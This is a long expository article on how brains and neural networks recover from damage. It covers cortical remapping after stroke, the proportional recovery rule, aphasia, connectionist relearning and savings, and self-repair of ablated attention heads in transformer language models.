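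The researchers used muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops nerve cells from firing, to silence different areas of the monkeys' brains. Silencing the premotor cortex on the damaged side removed the dexterity that the monkeys had regained, but silencing the remaining motor cortex had no effect on the recovered hand.

Neither a map nor a scan could have given this result. A map shows what a current can make an area do, not whether the animal needs that area. The second lesion also avoids a problem with Broca's patients, whose damage may have cut fibres that were only passing through, because muscimol acts on nerve cells and largely spares passing fibres. Muscimol also wears off, so the researchers could test several areas in the same animal and compare its performance before and after each injection.

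Silencing a brain area gives clearer evidence when a skill disappears than when it survives. If two areas can each support a movement, silencing either one alone may do no harm. A crude measure can also miss a deficit, as seems to have happened in 1999, when Liu and Rouiller counted all the pellets a monkey collected in a minute without separating easy slots from hard ones. Hoogewoud and colleagues, in the same laboratory, later examined seven monkeys, including the original two, and measured the time from first touching a pellet to lifting it out. By this measure, silencing what remained of the motor cortex impaired the recovered hand in all seven monkeys on at least one type of slot. In the original two, the effect appeared only on the horizontal slots.

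Makin and Krakauer treat the 1999 experiment as perhaps the strongest evidence against reorganisation, because the neighbouring motor cortex seemed to contribute nothing. The later results undermine that part of their argument but confirm that the premotor cortex matters. Silencing its upper part impaired every monkey in which the researchers tested that part separately. In an earlier experiment, silencing the same part in uninjured monkeys had not affected their dexterity. So the injured monkeys had come to depend on tissue they could previously do without.

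The motor cortex mattered most after small lesions, which leave more of it intact. In five of the seven monkeys, part of the original hand area survived, and the researchers aimed the drug at that part. The monkeys may have recovered by relying more on tissue that had always served the hand. The premotor cortex also had hand regions before the injury. On this evidence, nearby cortex clearly contributes to recovery, but nobody has shown that it takes on a new function.

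### The case for remapping

Researchers who defend remapping have evidence beyond the original maps. In *A form of motor cortical plasticity that correlates with recovery of function*, Ramanathan, Conner and Tuszynski (2006) stimulated rats' motor cortex for half a second at a time, much longer than usual. This produced whole movements, such as reaching, grasping or pulling back the forelimb, instead of twitches. They then made lesions centred on the area for pulling back. Of the 26 rats, 15 had five weeks of training and 11 had none.

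The trained rats regained about half of the ability they had lost. The cortical area where electrical stimulation made them pull back the limb was 90 per cent larger than in the untrained rats, but still only 64 per cent of its normal size. Trained rats with a larger area had recovered better, and differences in its size accounted for about half of the variation in their recovery. The sizes of the areas for reaching and grasping were not significantly related to recovery. This is stronger evidence that changes in the map aid recovery than a general expansion would be, because the area related to recovery was the one for the movement that the lesion had removed. But it is still a correlation, and relearning the movement better might have caused the area to grow larger.

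Ramanathan and colleagues also cite experiments that test whether changes in the map cause recovery. In some, destroying or silencing the newly responsive sites brought the deficit back. In another, researchers prevented the map from changing in rats by destroying cells that supply the cortex with the chemical acetylcholine, and the rats recovered much less. The review *Use it and/or lose it* treats this result as evidence that map change is necessary for recovery. But acetylcholine also supports learning, so the rats may have recovered less because they could not learn well, and the map may have stayed unchanged for the same reason.

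*Homotopic contralesional excitation suppresses spontaneous circuit repair and global network reconnections* presents a similar difficulty. Four weeks after a stroke, untreated mice again used both forelimbs about equally. In other mice, the researchers had repeatedly stimulated the healthy hemisphere at the area mirroring the stroke site. These mice still favoured the good limb, and their cortex had remapped less. The stimulation might have hindered recovery by limiting remapping, or it might have hindered recovery and remapping separately.

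New nerve fibres offer the best chance of finding reassignment, since they could give an area an output it never had. After damage to the forelimb area in rats, fibres from the hindlimb cortex can grow to the part of the spinal cord that controls the forelimb. *Somesthetic, Visual, and Auditory Feedback and Their Interactions* describes this as the hindlimb cortex taking over control of the forelimb, and reports that the growth correlates with recovery. This could meet Makin and Krakauer's first condition, a new output. A new computation would be harder to show, because controlling one leg may be much like controlling another.

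In squirrel monkeys, fibres from the premotor cortex grew into the hand region of the touch strip after a stroke in the motor cortex. Nudo suggests that these fibres may restore touch information to areas that control movement, but acknowledges that they may do nothing or interfere with recovery. The premotor hand area also grew when the stroke destroyed more than half of the motor cortex's hand area, and grew most after the largest lesions. It shrank after smaller lesions. This fits the second-lesion tests, in which monkeys with large lesions depended less on what remained of the motor cortex.

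Movement can return without the lost part of the map being replaced. *Identifying the role of the reticulospinal tract for strength and motor recovery* summarises an experiment in which macaques lost the elbow area of the motor cortex on one side and then trained intensively. They could reach again within a few weeks, and by 16 weeks were almost as fast as before. The elbow area had not reappeared, but researchers could now move the affected arm by stimulating more sites in a part of the brainstem that sends its own fibres to the spinal cord. This route can support reaching but is less suited to moving one finger at a time, which may be why patients often regain use of the shoulder and elbow before the fingers.

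### Looking for neurons that switch

If surviving cells take over the work of dead ones, researchers should be able to see them change. *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits* (Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues, 2021) looked for this change in the touch cortex of mice. Each whisker has its own cluster of cells there, called a barrel, but some cells in each barrel respond to neighbouring whiskers. The researchers caused a stroke that destroyed the barrel for one whisker, C1. The mice's nerve cells glowed when active, so the researchers could record from the same region through a small window in the skull before the stroke and for weeks after it.

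Before the stroke, 13.9 per cent of the recorded cells in a nearby barrel responded to the C1 whisker. That share fell below 2 per cent after five days and was still below its starting level after a month. It should have risen if these cells were making up for the lost barrel. In a second group of mice, the share in the surrounding cortex returned to its original level within one to two months but did not go above it.

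The researchers then tried to encourage a takeover by plucking every whisker on that side except C1, starting a day after the stroke, so that the mice had to rely on it. In healthy mice, plucking makes many cells switch towards the remaining whisker. After the stroke, it did not raise the number of C1 cells above the original level, but it made the existing ones more reliable. Thirteen days after the stroke, these cells responded to 30.8 per cent of touches, compared with 23.2 per cent before it.

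The result is strong evidence against a large takeover in this part of the cortex. A few cells could still have switched, because a few gains could have cancelled out a few losses. Zeiger and colleagues acknowledge that other areas may behave differently. An earlier study of the limb areas in mice found some cells that responded to more than one limb after a stroke, although it compared different animals before and after. The whisker study concerns touch, so it can't show how a hand learns to move again.

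### Patients followed for a year

Brain scans of stroke patients often show unusual activity, such as strong responses in the healthy hemisphere when the weak hand moves. But patients almost never have a scan from before the stroke, so it's hard to know what has changed. Repeated scans during recovery at least show whether activity changes as movement improves.

Makin and Krakauer describe a long-term study, reported by Ejaz and colleagues in 2018 and Branscheidt and colleagues in 2022, that followed patients from the first weeks after a stroke until a year later. The patients' control of the arm and hand improved substantially, but activity in the motor cortex when they pressed keys with single fingers of the weak hand did not change significantly. The researchers also found no systematic difference between patients in early recovery and healthy people in how activity rose and fell together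 across five movement and touch areas in each hemisphere.

These findings are evidence against any large rearrangement that develops as the patients improve. They can't exclude smaller ones, because each point in a scan averages the activity of many cells, and a stroke can alter the blood flow that the scans depend on. The patients may also have recovered in different ways, which averaging their results would hide. Other studies have linked better recovery to more activity in premotor areas. Nudo also describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses over the premotor cortex on the damaged side slowed stroke patients' reactions but not those of healthy people. Muscimol had a similar effect on the monkeys.

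### Does everyone regain the same share?

In 2008 Prabhakaran and colleagues, including Krakauer, proposed that most patients regain a fixed share of the movement they have lost. They used the Fugl-Meyer scale, which rates control of the arm from 0 to 66. The proportional recovery rule, as researchers now call it, is roughly:

gain after three months = 0.7 × (66 − first score)

A patient who scores 26 in the first days has lost 40 points, so the rule predicts a gain of 28 and a final score of 54. If the rule held regardless of treatment, recovery would seem to depend mainly on a biological process that ordinary therapy hardly affects.

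Early studies reported that the rule accounted for more than 80 per cent of the differences in patients' gains. In *Recovery after stroke: not so proportional after all?* (2019), Hope and colleagues argued that such figures can be misleading because they compare the loss (66 minus the first score) with the gain (the final score minus the first score), and both include the first score. Four invented patients show the problem.

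| Patient | First score | Final score | Points lost at first | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 55 | 56 | 45 |
| B | 10 | 65 | 56 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 16 | 5 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 16 | 15 |

The first scores don't predict these patients' final scores, since a patient who starts at 10 is as likely to finish at 55 or 65 as one who starts at 50. But the correlation between points lost and points gained is 0.97, which makes recovery look almost perfectly predictable. The scale's upper limit adds to the problem because final scores bunch near 66. Many researchers also left out severely affected patients who had not recovered as the rule predicts, which makes the rule fit the remaining patients better.

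Bonkhoff and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for these problems in *Bringing proportional recovery into proportion*, using records of 385 patients. A model based on the rule explained only 32 per cent of the variation in gains among the patients the rule was supposed to fit. Across all patients, those with more movement left after the stroke tended to improve more, which makes sense if recovery depends on surviving pathways. Much early recovery may still happen without special treatment, but the rule is poor evidence that all patients regain the same share.

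### Early and intensive training

Timing may matter because the weeks after a stroke resemble a sensitive period in childhood. *Aberrant cortical activity, functional connectivity, and neural assembly architecture after photothrombotic stroke* describes plasticity as greatest in the first few weeks and declining over months. In rats, rehabilitation helped most when it began five days after a stroke and somewhat less when it began at 14 days. Rats that started at 30 days moved no better than rats that had no rehabilitation. The squirrel monkeys that started training after a month are a partial exception, because they lost hand territory but still recovered their skill.

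Starting rehabilitation within hours of a stroke can do harm. The largest trial of very early activity, AVERT (2015), assigned 2,104 patients either to usual care or to getting out of bed sooner and more often, beginning within 24 hours. Three months later, 46 per cent of the early group had little or no disability, compared with 50 per cent of the others. *Neural repair mechanisms after ischemic stroke* also warns against training in the first 24 hours, but reports a consensus that starting within two weeks is highly effective.

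Dromerick and colleagues (2021) tested the idea of a sensitive period in 72 patients. Some received 20 extra hours of arm training, starting within 30 days of the stroke, after two to three months, or after at least six months. The rest received only their usual therapy. A year after the stroke, patients who had started at two to three months were 6.9 points ahead of the usual-therapy group on a 57-point test of everyday arm use. Those who had started within 30 days were 5.3 points ahead. Those who had started latest were 2.4 points ahead, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The trial supports early training, but it had too few patients in each group to locate the best starting time precisely.

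More training may also improve what patients can do without restoring their original movements. In a trial of 24 patients in the first weeks after a stroke, Krakauer and colleagues (2021) compared 30 hours of exploratory arm movements in a video game with the same amount of conventional therapy. The two groups did equally well. Compared with similar patients from an earlier study who had received ordinary care, both groups did better on a test of everyday arm use, but not clearly better on the Fugl-Meyer scale, which measures control of movement more directly. The extra training may have helped patients use the control they had, including by compensating for lost movements.

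Patients can improve long after this early period. In the first months, failed attempts may discourage them from using the weak hand, so they use it less than they could. Nudo describes a treatment for this, constraint-induced movement therapy, in which patients restrain the good hand and practise with the weak one. Improvement from this therapy need not involve any reassignment, because the patient still had part of the ability but had stopped using it.

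### Adults who lose language

About 30 per cent of adults who have a stroke develop aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Heimgärtner and colleagues cite evidence that most improve during the first six months and some much later, but fewer than 24 per cent recover fully within 18 months. Damage to the upper part of the temporal lobe is especially likely to cause lasting problems. Adults who recover rely heavily on what remains of the language network in the left hemisphere.

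The right hemisphere may temporarily help language recover after a stroke. Saur and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamics of language reorganization after stroke*, scanned 14 patients with aphasia three times. In the first days, the surviving language areas on the left responded weakly to speech. About two weeks after the stroke, activity had increased in both hemispheres, most strongly in the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area. Patients with larger increases had improved more. By the last scan, many months later, the strongest activity had returned to the left and the patients' language had improved further.

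One interpretation is that the right hemisphere supports language until the left recovers. Another is that understanding speech had become hard work, and the right frontal lobe was responding to the effort, as the multiple-demand network does in healthy people. The scans cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because they don't show what would happen without the right hemisphere.

*The right hemisphere is not unitary in its role in aphasia recovery* (Turkeltaub and colleagues, 2012) describes a case closer to a second-lesion test. The patient had long-standing aphasia from a left-hemisphere stroke. When researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress part of her right frontal lobe, she became better at naming things. Some months later she had a stroke in the right hemisphere, and her language got worse. Part of the right hemisphere therefore seems to have been interfering with her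 speech while other parts were supporting it. However, this is only one patient, and a new stroke can impair language indirectly by affecting attention or alertness.

After a stroke around birth, the right hemisphere can develop a full language network. An adult's right hemisphere, which has played a minor role in language for decades, can respond to words and help with their meaning, but it seldom takes over grammar and fluent speech from the left hemisphere.

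Older children also recover language better than adults, but a shift of language to the right hemisphere doesn't explain why. Heimgärtner and colleagues report that language rarely shifts when the stroke happens after the age of two or three, yet lasting aphasia is extremely rare in children and adolescents. The surviving left-hemisphere tissue may be healthier or more adaptable in a child. Many adults who have a stroke already have diseased blood vessels and earlier, unnoticed damage, so they may have less intact tissue to support recovery.

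## Why damaged neural networks relearn faster than they first learned

Researchers cannot measure how much effort a stroke patient once put into learning to speak, or reproduce the same stroke in the same patient. In the 1980s, some psychologists and computer scientists used simulations instead. They trained a small neural network on a task such as reading, damaged it by deleting connections or adding random noise to its weights, and trained it again. By saving a copy of the damaged weights, they could try several courses of retraining on the same lesion.

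In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported that a simulated neural network relearned its task quickly after they disturbed its weights with noise. It also improved on items they had left out of the retraining. Both results suggest that a network can fail at a task while its weights still hold much of what it learned.

### Savings

The usual measure of what remains is much older than neural networks. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later learned the same lists again. In *Memory* (1885), he used the time he saved on relearning as a measure of how much he had retained. In general form, savings are:

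S = 1 − (effort to relearn / effort to learn from nothing)

If a list took 40 minutes to learn at first and 10 minutes to relearn, savings (S) is 0.75. A value of 0 means the earlier learning no longer helps, and a negative value means it slows relearning. Savings can be high even when a person can't recall a single item. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that the measure does not depend on how strongly someone first learned the material.

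Researchers usually measure a network's effort by the number of training examples or full passes through the training set. The best comparison is a similar network that has never learned the items. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake a general ability to learn such material for memory of the items.

### A hundred associations and two weights

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, studied how a network recovers items it has not practised again. They used a network with ten input units, a hidden layer of 100 units and ten output units, and taught it 100 random pairs of patterns, each pattern a string of ten zeros and ones. After 1,300 sweeps it knew every pair. They then disturbed its weights by teaching it five new pairs, and retrained it on 50 of the old ones. In the first sweeps of retraining, it improved almost as much on the other 50. When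 they retrained it on only ten pairs, the effect on the other 90 was still strong.

The pairs were random, so learning one gave no clue to another, but the network stored all of them in the same weights. Retraining on some pairs pushed those weights back towards their old values, which also improved the network's recall of the rest. Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting blurred photographs. Someone with a sharp and a blurred picture of the same scene can work out how the camera blurs and use that to correct its other pictures.

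A network with two weights is enough to show how this works. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose its weights are (1, 1) and it has learned two items. Item A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and item B has input (0.6, 0.8) and target 1.4. Both outputs are correct, because 1 + 0 = 1 and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

Damage now sets the weights to (0, 0). The network outputs 0 for both items, so its error, the target minus the output, is 1 on A and 1.4 on B. The researcher retrains it on A alone. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and A's second input is 0, so only the first weight changes. It rises until A is correct, and the weights are then (1, 0). The network outputs 0.6 for B, so the error on B has fallen from 1.4 to 0.8 without any training on that item.

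The gain depends on how much the two inputs overlap. To calculate the overlap, multiply the matching inputs and add the results: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Since A's input has length 1, the rule after fully relearning A is:

new error on B = old error on B − (overlap × old error on A)

Here that is 1.4 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Two variations show when the effect disappears or does harm.

| Case | B's input and target | Weights after damage | Weights after relearning A | Error on B before | Error on B after |
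|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping inputs | (0.6, 0.8), 1.4 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Inputs at right angles | (0, 1), 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Errors of opposite sign | (0.6, 0.8), 1.4 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | −0.2 | −0.8 |

When the inputs are at right angles, their overlap is 0. B depends only on the second weight, which relearning A does not change, so none of B returns.

In the last case, the damage has lowered one weight and raised the other. The output is too low for A but slightly too high for B, at 1.6 instead of 1.4. Relearning A raises the first weight, which pushes the output for B further above its target, to 2.2. Yet the weights are now closer to their original values, with the distance down from 1.41 to 1. Moving closer to the old weights therefore doesn't guarantee that every old item improves.

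### Why the gains usually outweigh the losses

Hinton and Plaut considered damage that moves the weights a fixed distance in a random direction. If two inputs overlap, the damage tends to push both outputs the same way, so their errors usually have the same sign. With the inputs in the example, the first small step of retraining on A reduces the error on B for about 70 per cent of damage directions, regardless of the size of the damage. The benefit fades as retraining continues, because practice on A can correct less and less of the error that remains on B.

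The effect is larger when a network relearns many items at once. Hinton and Plaut calculated that, in a simplified network with no hidden layer and inputs of 0 or 1, a small training step on one random item helps another, on average, a quarter as much as training on that other item directly. If the network relearns 50 of 100 items, each item left out gets 50 quarter-steps, or 12.5 steps in all, while each retrained item gets one full step and 49 quarter-steps, or 13.25. The items left out therefore improve 94 per cent as fast as the retrained ones at the start. With only ten retrained items, the figure is 77 per cent.

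How much retraining one item helps restore another depends on how much their inputs overlap. If input values can be positive or negative and average 0, two random input vectors in a large network are nearly at right angles, so retraining one item does little for another. But a larger network can also hold more items, so retraining the same fraction of them can have as much effect as in a smaller network, because many small contributions add up.

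The example with two weights does not fully explain faster relearning. An untrained network could also start at (0, 0), and learning A would reduce its error on B by just as much, so the savings would be zero. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* therefore distinguishes recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. It reports that networks with a hidden layer can show recovery without generalisation, and that networks recovered more when their weights moved further back towards their old values.

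Hidden layers probably also explain much of the speed of relearning. An untrained network has to learn what each hidden unit should respond to. Moderate damage preserves much of that learning, so retraining mainly has to correct the weights that changed. If the damage erased every weight, this advantage would disappear.

Stone and Jupp prove in *Free-Lunch Learning* that when a network stores associations across shared weights, relearning some of them necessarily brings back unpractised ones, though only on the whole, since errors of opposite sign produce exceptions. They suggest that the same thing happens when someone relearns a few words of a forgotten language and others come back. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut knew of no well-controlled study of the effect in people. They also noted that, with enough training, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, which would weaken the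 effect.

### Which words to practise

A therapist can't practise every word with a patient, so it would help to know when practice on some words improves others. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describes EE, a man who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a head injury. Therapists used pictures of the words' meanings to teach him 12 of 24 words containing "ough", such as "cough" and "bough". He went from reading four of those 12 correctly to reading all of them, and from one to seven of the 12 he had not practised. Other patients with reading or writing problems have improved only on the words they practised.

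To find out why, Plaut damaged a network that Hinton and Tim Shallice had designed to turn 40 short written words into sets of features representing their meanings. One group of connections ran from the letters to a hidden layer, and another from the hidden layer to the meanings. A separate "clean-up" circuit corrected small errors in the meaning. Plaut deleted either 30 per cent of the connections from the letters or half of those from the clean-up units to the meaning units. Either lesion reduced accuracy to about 20 per cent. He then retrained the network on 20 of the words.

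After damage to the clean-up circuit, the practised words passed 90 per cent in fewer than 20 sweeps. The other 20 words rose from 20 to 68 per cent, although the damaged network was not retrained on them. After damage near the letters, the practised words took more than 40 sweeps to reach 90 per cent, and the other words did not improve.

Plaut attributes the difference to how consistent each part's task is. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a change that helps "cat" is likely to help "dog". But "cat" and "cot" look alike and mean different things, so a change near the letters that helps one need not help the other. As in the example with two weights, practice transfers when different items need the same weights to move in the same direction. If this also applies to patients, a therapist might be able to infer which stage of reading the injury has affected from the extent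 to which practice on some words improves others. Patients such as EE fit the idea but don't test it, because nobody knows from other evidence which stage they have lost.

In a second simulation, Plaut tested which words are best to practise, using 100 invented words in a single category. Half had meanings close to the category's typical member, as a robin is a typical bird, and half had more unusual meanings. After damage, practice on the unusual words helped unpractised words more than practice on the typical ones did, mainly because practising typical words made the network worse at unusual ones. A varied set of unusual words still averages out near the centre of the category, but a set of typical words gives the network little information about the category's edges. Plaut (1996) reached the same conclusion in a longer paper with the same main title.

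Other researchers have used damaged networks to compare treatments. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph adapted a model of word reading to predict which therapies would work best for people who have trouble reading after brain damage. *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models* (Grasemann, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated patients to help choose which of a person's two languages to treat.

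### A model with two unequal hemispheres

These networks relearned with whatever the damage had spared. The model in Chang and Lambon Ralph (2020), *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants*, could also shift work from one side to the other. It learned to repeat words of three speech sounds, receiving the sounds one at a time and then producing them in order. Two separate pathways, which stood for the left and right hemispheres, connected a shared input to a shared output. Each pathway had two hidden layers, with 60 units per layer on the left and 30 on the right.

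The model practised 200 words over 300,000 presentations, until it repeated more than 98 per cent of them correctly. The researchers did not program it to favour the left pathway, but this larger pathway came to contribute more to the output, and its units were also more active on average. The researchers measured each pathway's contribution by cutting the other off from the input and recording what still reached the output.

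They then simulated strokes by disabling 10 to 100 per cent of the units in the first hidden layer on one side and adding noise to that layer's connections. Retraining lasted another 100,000 presentations. For the first 10,000, they also limited how well the surviving units in the damaged layer could learn, to imitate the period just after a stroke. Leaving out this limit made little difference.

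After damage to half of the left layer, the model could repeat almost nothing at first and later recovered only in part. Similar damage on the right caused a small, brief loss. The model could compensate for damage to roughly a third of the left layer, but greater damage caused lasting problems. This broadly matches patients, who are far more likely to have lasting trouble repeating words after a stroke on the left, although damage on the right affected the model less than it affects some patients.

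The weaker right side takes on more of the task through ordinary training. After each word, the training procedure compares the output with the correct sounds and adjusts the surviving connections on both sides to reduce the error. If the left side has few working units, it can correct only part of the error, so changes on the right correct more of it. Connections first strengthen overall, which raises activity, and then become better tuned to individual words.

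Activity in the model's right pathway can rise well before it improves accuracy. After moderate damage on the left, the right pathway quickly became more active, but the model's accuracy hardly changed until much later. Chang and Lambon Ralph also measured how well the activity in each hidden layer reflected which words sound alike. After mild damage on the left, accuracy correlated with this measure on the left (0.92) but not on the right. After severe damage, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.69 in the two layers on the right, and only about 0.3 on the left. So the right side began to carry much of the useful information only when the left had lost most of its units.

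The mildly damaged model also reproduced the sequence that Saur's group saw in stroke patients, in which activity shifted to the right and later back to the left. The temporary activity on the right did not track the improvement in the model's accuracy, which is a reason not to assume that such activity restores speech in patients.

Chang and Lambon Ralph attribute the incomplete recovery after severe damage to the right side's lack of capacity. But they chose 30 units partly because a model with a single pathway of that size could just support the task, so capacity may not be the only obstacle. Other possible obstacles are that retraining was only a third as long as the original training, and that the right side began it with weights suited to a minor role.

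Some neurologists think that a healthy left hemisphere holds back the right through the fibres that join them, and that a stroke on the left releases the right. The model recovered in much the same way without any connections between its two sides. When the researchers added connections and let training set their weights, not all of them became inhibitory. When the researchers allowed only inhibitory connections, training set most of the weights close to zero. So the pattern of recovery doesn't require one hemisphere to suppress the other, though real hemispheres may still do so.

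The right pathway in this model already received the same sounds and helped to produce the same words before the damage, so it does more of its old work rather than acquiring a new function. In that respect the model resembles the mirror-image account of children who develop language on the right after an early stroke. *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, by Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, shows another consequence of sharing a task across two sides. In their network, as in people and animals, damage to one side did far less harm than the same amount spread over both.

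### What the models take for granted

Most of these simulations learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to calculate how each weight should change. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do this, because it is unclear how a connection deep in the cortex would receive so precise a correction. Chang and Lambon Ralph acknowledge the problem but cite a recent proposal for how the brain might do something similar. The basic result doesn't depend on the exact procedure, since any method that moves shared weights back towards their old values could also restore unpractised items.

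Simulated patients also get unusually good therapy. The network gets the correct answer after each of tens of thousands of attempts, and never tires or gives up. Its vocabulary is tiny, and in Chang and Lambon Ralph's model the words have no meanings. The speed at which a model relearns therefore doesn't predict how many hours of practice a person would need.

A more basic assumption is that the units are interchangeable. Before training, hidden units in the same layer differ only in their random starting weights, so any of them could learn any part of the task. *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that the cortex is not like this at any age, because each area's function depends on its cell types and its particular connections to the rest of the brain. If so, the models may describe recovery well within one area, or between two mirror-image areas that already share a task. They can't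 show that an area built for touch could learn to handle speech, because they assume the flexibility this would require.

The models' capacity to learn also stays constant unless the researcher changes it. In Chang and Lambon Ralph's simulation, units outside the damaged layer learned as readily after the lesion as before. A model without sensitive periods can't explain why the same loss has different effects at different ages.

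## How a language model compensates at once for a disabled part

The networks in these simulations recovered because researchers trained them again, but a language model can offset part of a loss without any training. When a researcher disables one part of the model, later parts often change their outputs on the very next word, and the model's answer suffers less than expected. This is called self-repair. The later parts are applying the same weights to a different input, so whatever makes up for the loss must already have been in the model.

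### Direct and total effect

Most language models are transformers, which process each token in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so the stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. After the last layer, the model rescales this sum to a standard size (normalisation) and converts it into a score for every possible next token. Tokens with higher scores are more likely.

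A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, followed by a block of neurons called an MLP, which works on each token separately. The contributions of these parts add up, so a researcher can calculate how much one head's output raises or lowers the score of the right token. This is the head's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the score when the researcher replaces the head's output and lets all the later layers respond.

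Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between what a head directly adds to the right token's score and how far the score falls when the head is ablated. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the score falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, because later parts of the model depended on the head's output and did worse without it.

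### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Mary" normally scores 2.57 points higher than "John", and that disabling all three name movers reduces this lead by only 0.28. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, make up for most of the loss. Disabling both groups together does 1.9 times the combined damage of disabling each group alone.

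Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while preventing the backup heads they had identified from changing their outputs, and the lead shrank sharply. Like silencing the premotor cortex of a recovered monkey, this shows that the behaviour depends on the parts that seem to compensate.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and reported it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain player plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more to the score of the leading answer, which reminded them of the mythical Hydra growing new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. Together, these two changes restored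 about 70 per cent of the lost score at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

Chinchilla 7B repairs itself even though it was trained without dropout, which Wang's group had suspected was the cause of self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would have the same effect, but they did not test this.

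Rushing and Nanda disabled single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model hardly made up for the lost head, while at other times the correct token's score rose above its original level.

They attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the effect to normalisation. Suppose the parts of a model together add 12 in favour of the right token, and normalisation divides the total by 2, giving a score of 6. One head supplied 1 of the 12, so its direct effect is 0.5. Without it the total is 11, but the stream is smaller, so the divisor might fall to 1.95. The score is then 5.64, a loss of 0.36 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has changed its output.

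### Parts that stop pulling the other way

Some self-repair happens because a part that was suppressing the right answer now suppresses it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of whatever word the model is about to produce. When the name movers are ablated, these heads have less of a signal to suppress, so they suppress less. They account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in that case. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

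In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these core neurons in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have had for the opposite statement, and measured how other neurons and similar small units responded.

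As the researchers varied the core's signal, the other units' contributions changed roughly in a straight line. A backup that switched on only when the core failed would have shown a flat contribution at first and then a rise. Lines that the researchers fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well. Of 81 units they tested, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. One opposing neuron in Gemma normally lowered the score of the right verdict by 2.1, but raised it by 3.9 when the researchers reversed the core's signal strongly enough. The neuron was still opposing the core, which now favoured the wrong verdict.

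This resembles unmasking in the cortex, and self-repair is unlikely to be a form of reassignment, because the compensating part continues its usual computation. But the experiment covers only one task, and the researchers chose units whose outputs were linked to words such as "true" and "lie". Other tasks may involve backups that are inactive until something fails.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reduced opposition explains only part of the compensation in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The researchers gave the model sentences like the one about Mary and John and ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the right name. The rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the lost lead. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 points, normalisation about 0.14, and changes in all the other parts 0.51. That last figure could include changes in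 opposing parts that the test for suppression missed, so it doesn't refute Ahmad's explanation.

Estimates of normalisation's share of the repair also differ, at about 14 per cent in GPT-2 XL and at most 4.5 per cent in Ahmad's experiments. One likely reason is that Ahmad and colleagues swapped one natural value for another, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream the way deleting a part does.

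### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. They adjusted the ablations so that each model lost 0.5 points of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, made up for all of the loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, made up for only about a quarter.

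The small model had more suppression to release, 1.1 points compared with 0.2. Its lead for the right name was larger partway through its layers than in the final answer, and later heads reduced it. In the two largest models, the lead kept growing to the end. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models produce the right answer more precisely and need less correction afterwards, but they have not shown that this causes the difference.

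In another test, they held certain later heads at their normal outputs so that those heads couldn't respond to the ablation. The table shows the results for three of the models, measured in points of the right name's lead.

| Model size (weights) | Direct contribution removed | Lead lost | Lead lost with backup heads held | Lead lost with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
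| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The negative number means the small model's lead grew slightly. Holding the backup heads fixed worsened the results in every model, so the large ones still have useful backups. The losses larger than the amount removed suggest that the ablated heads had also been feeding later parts of the model, which did worse without them.

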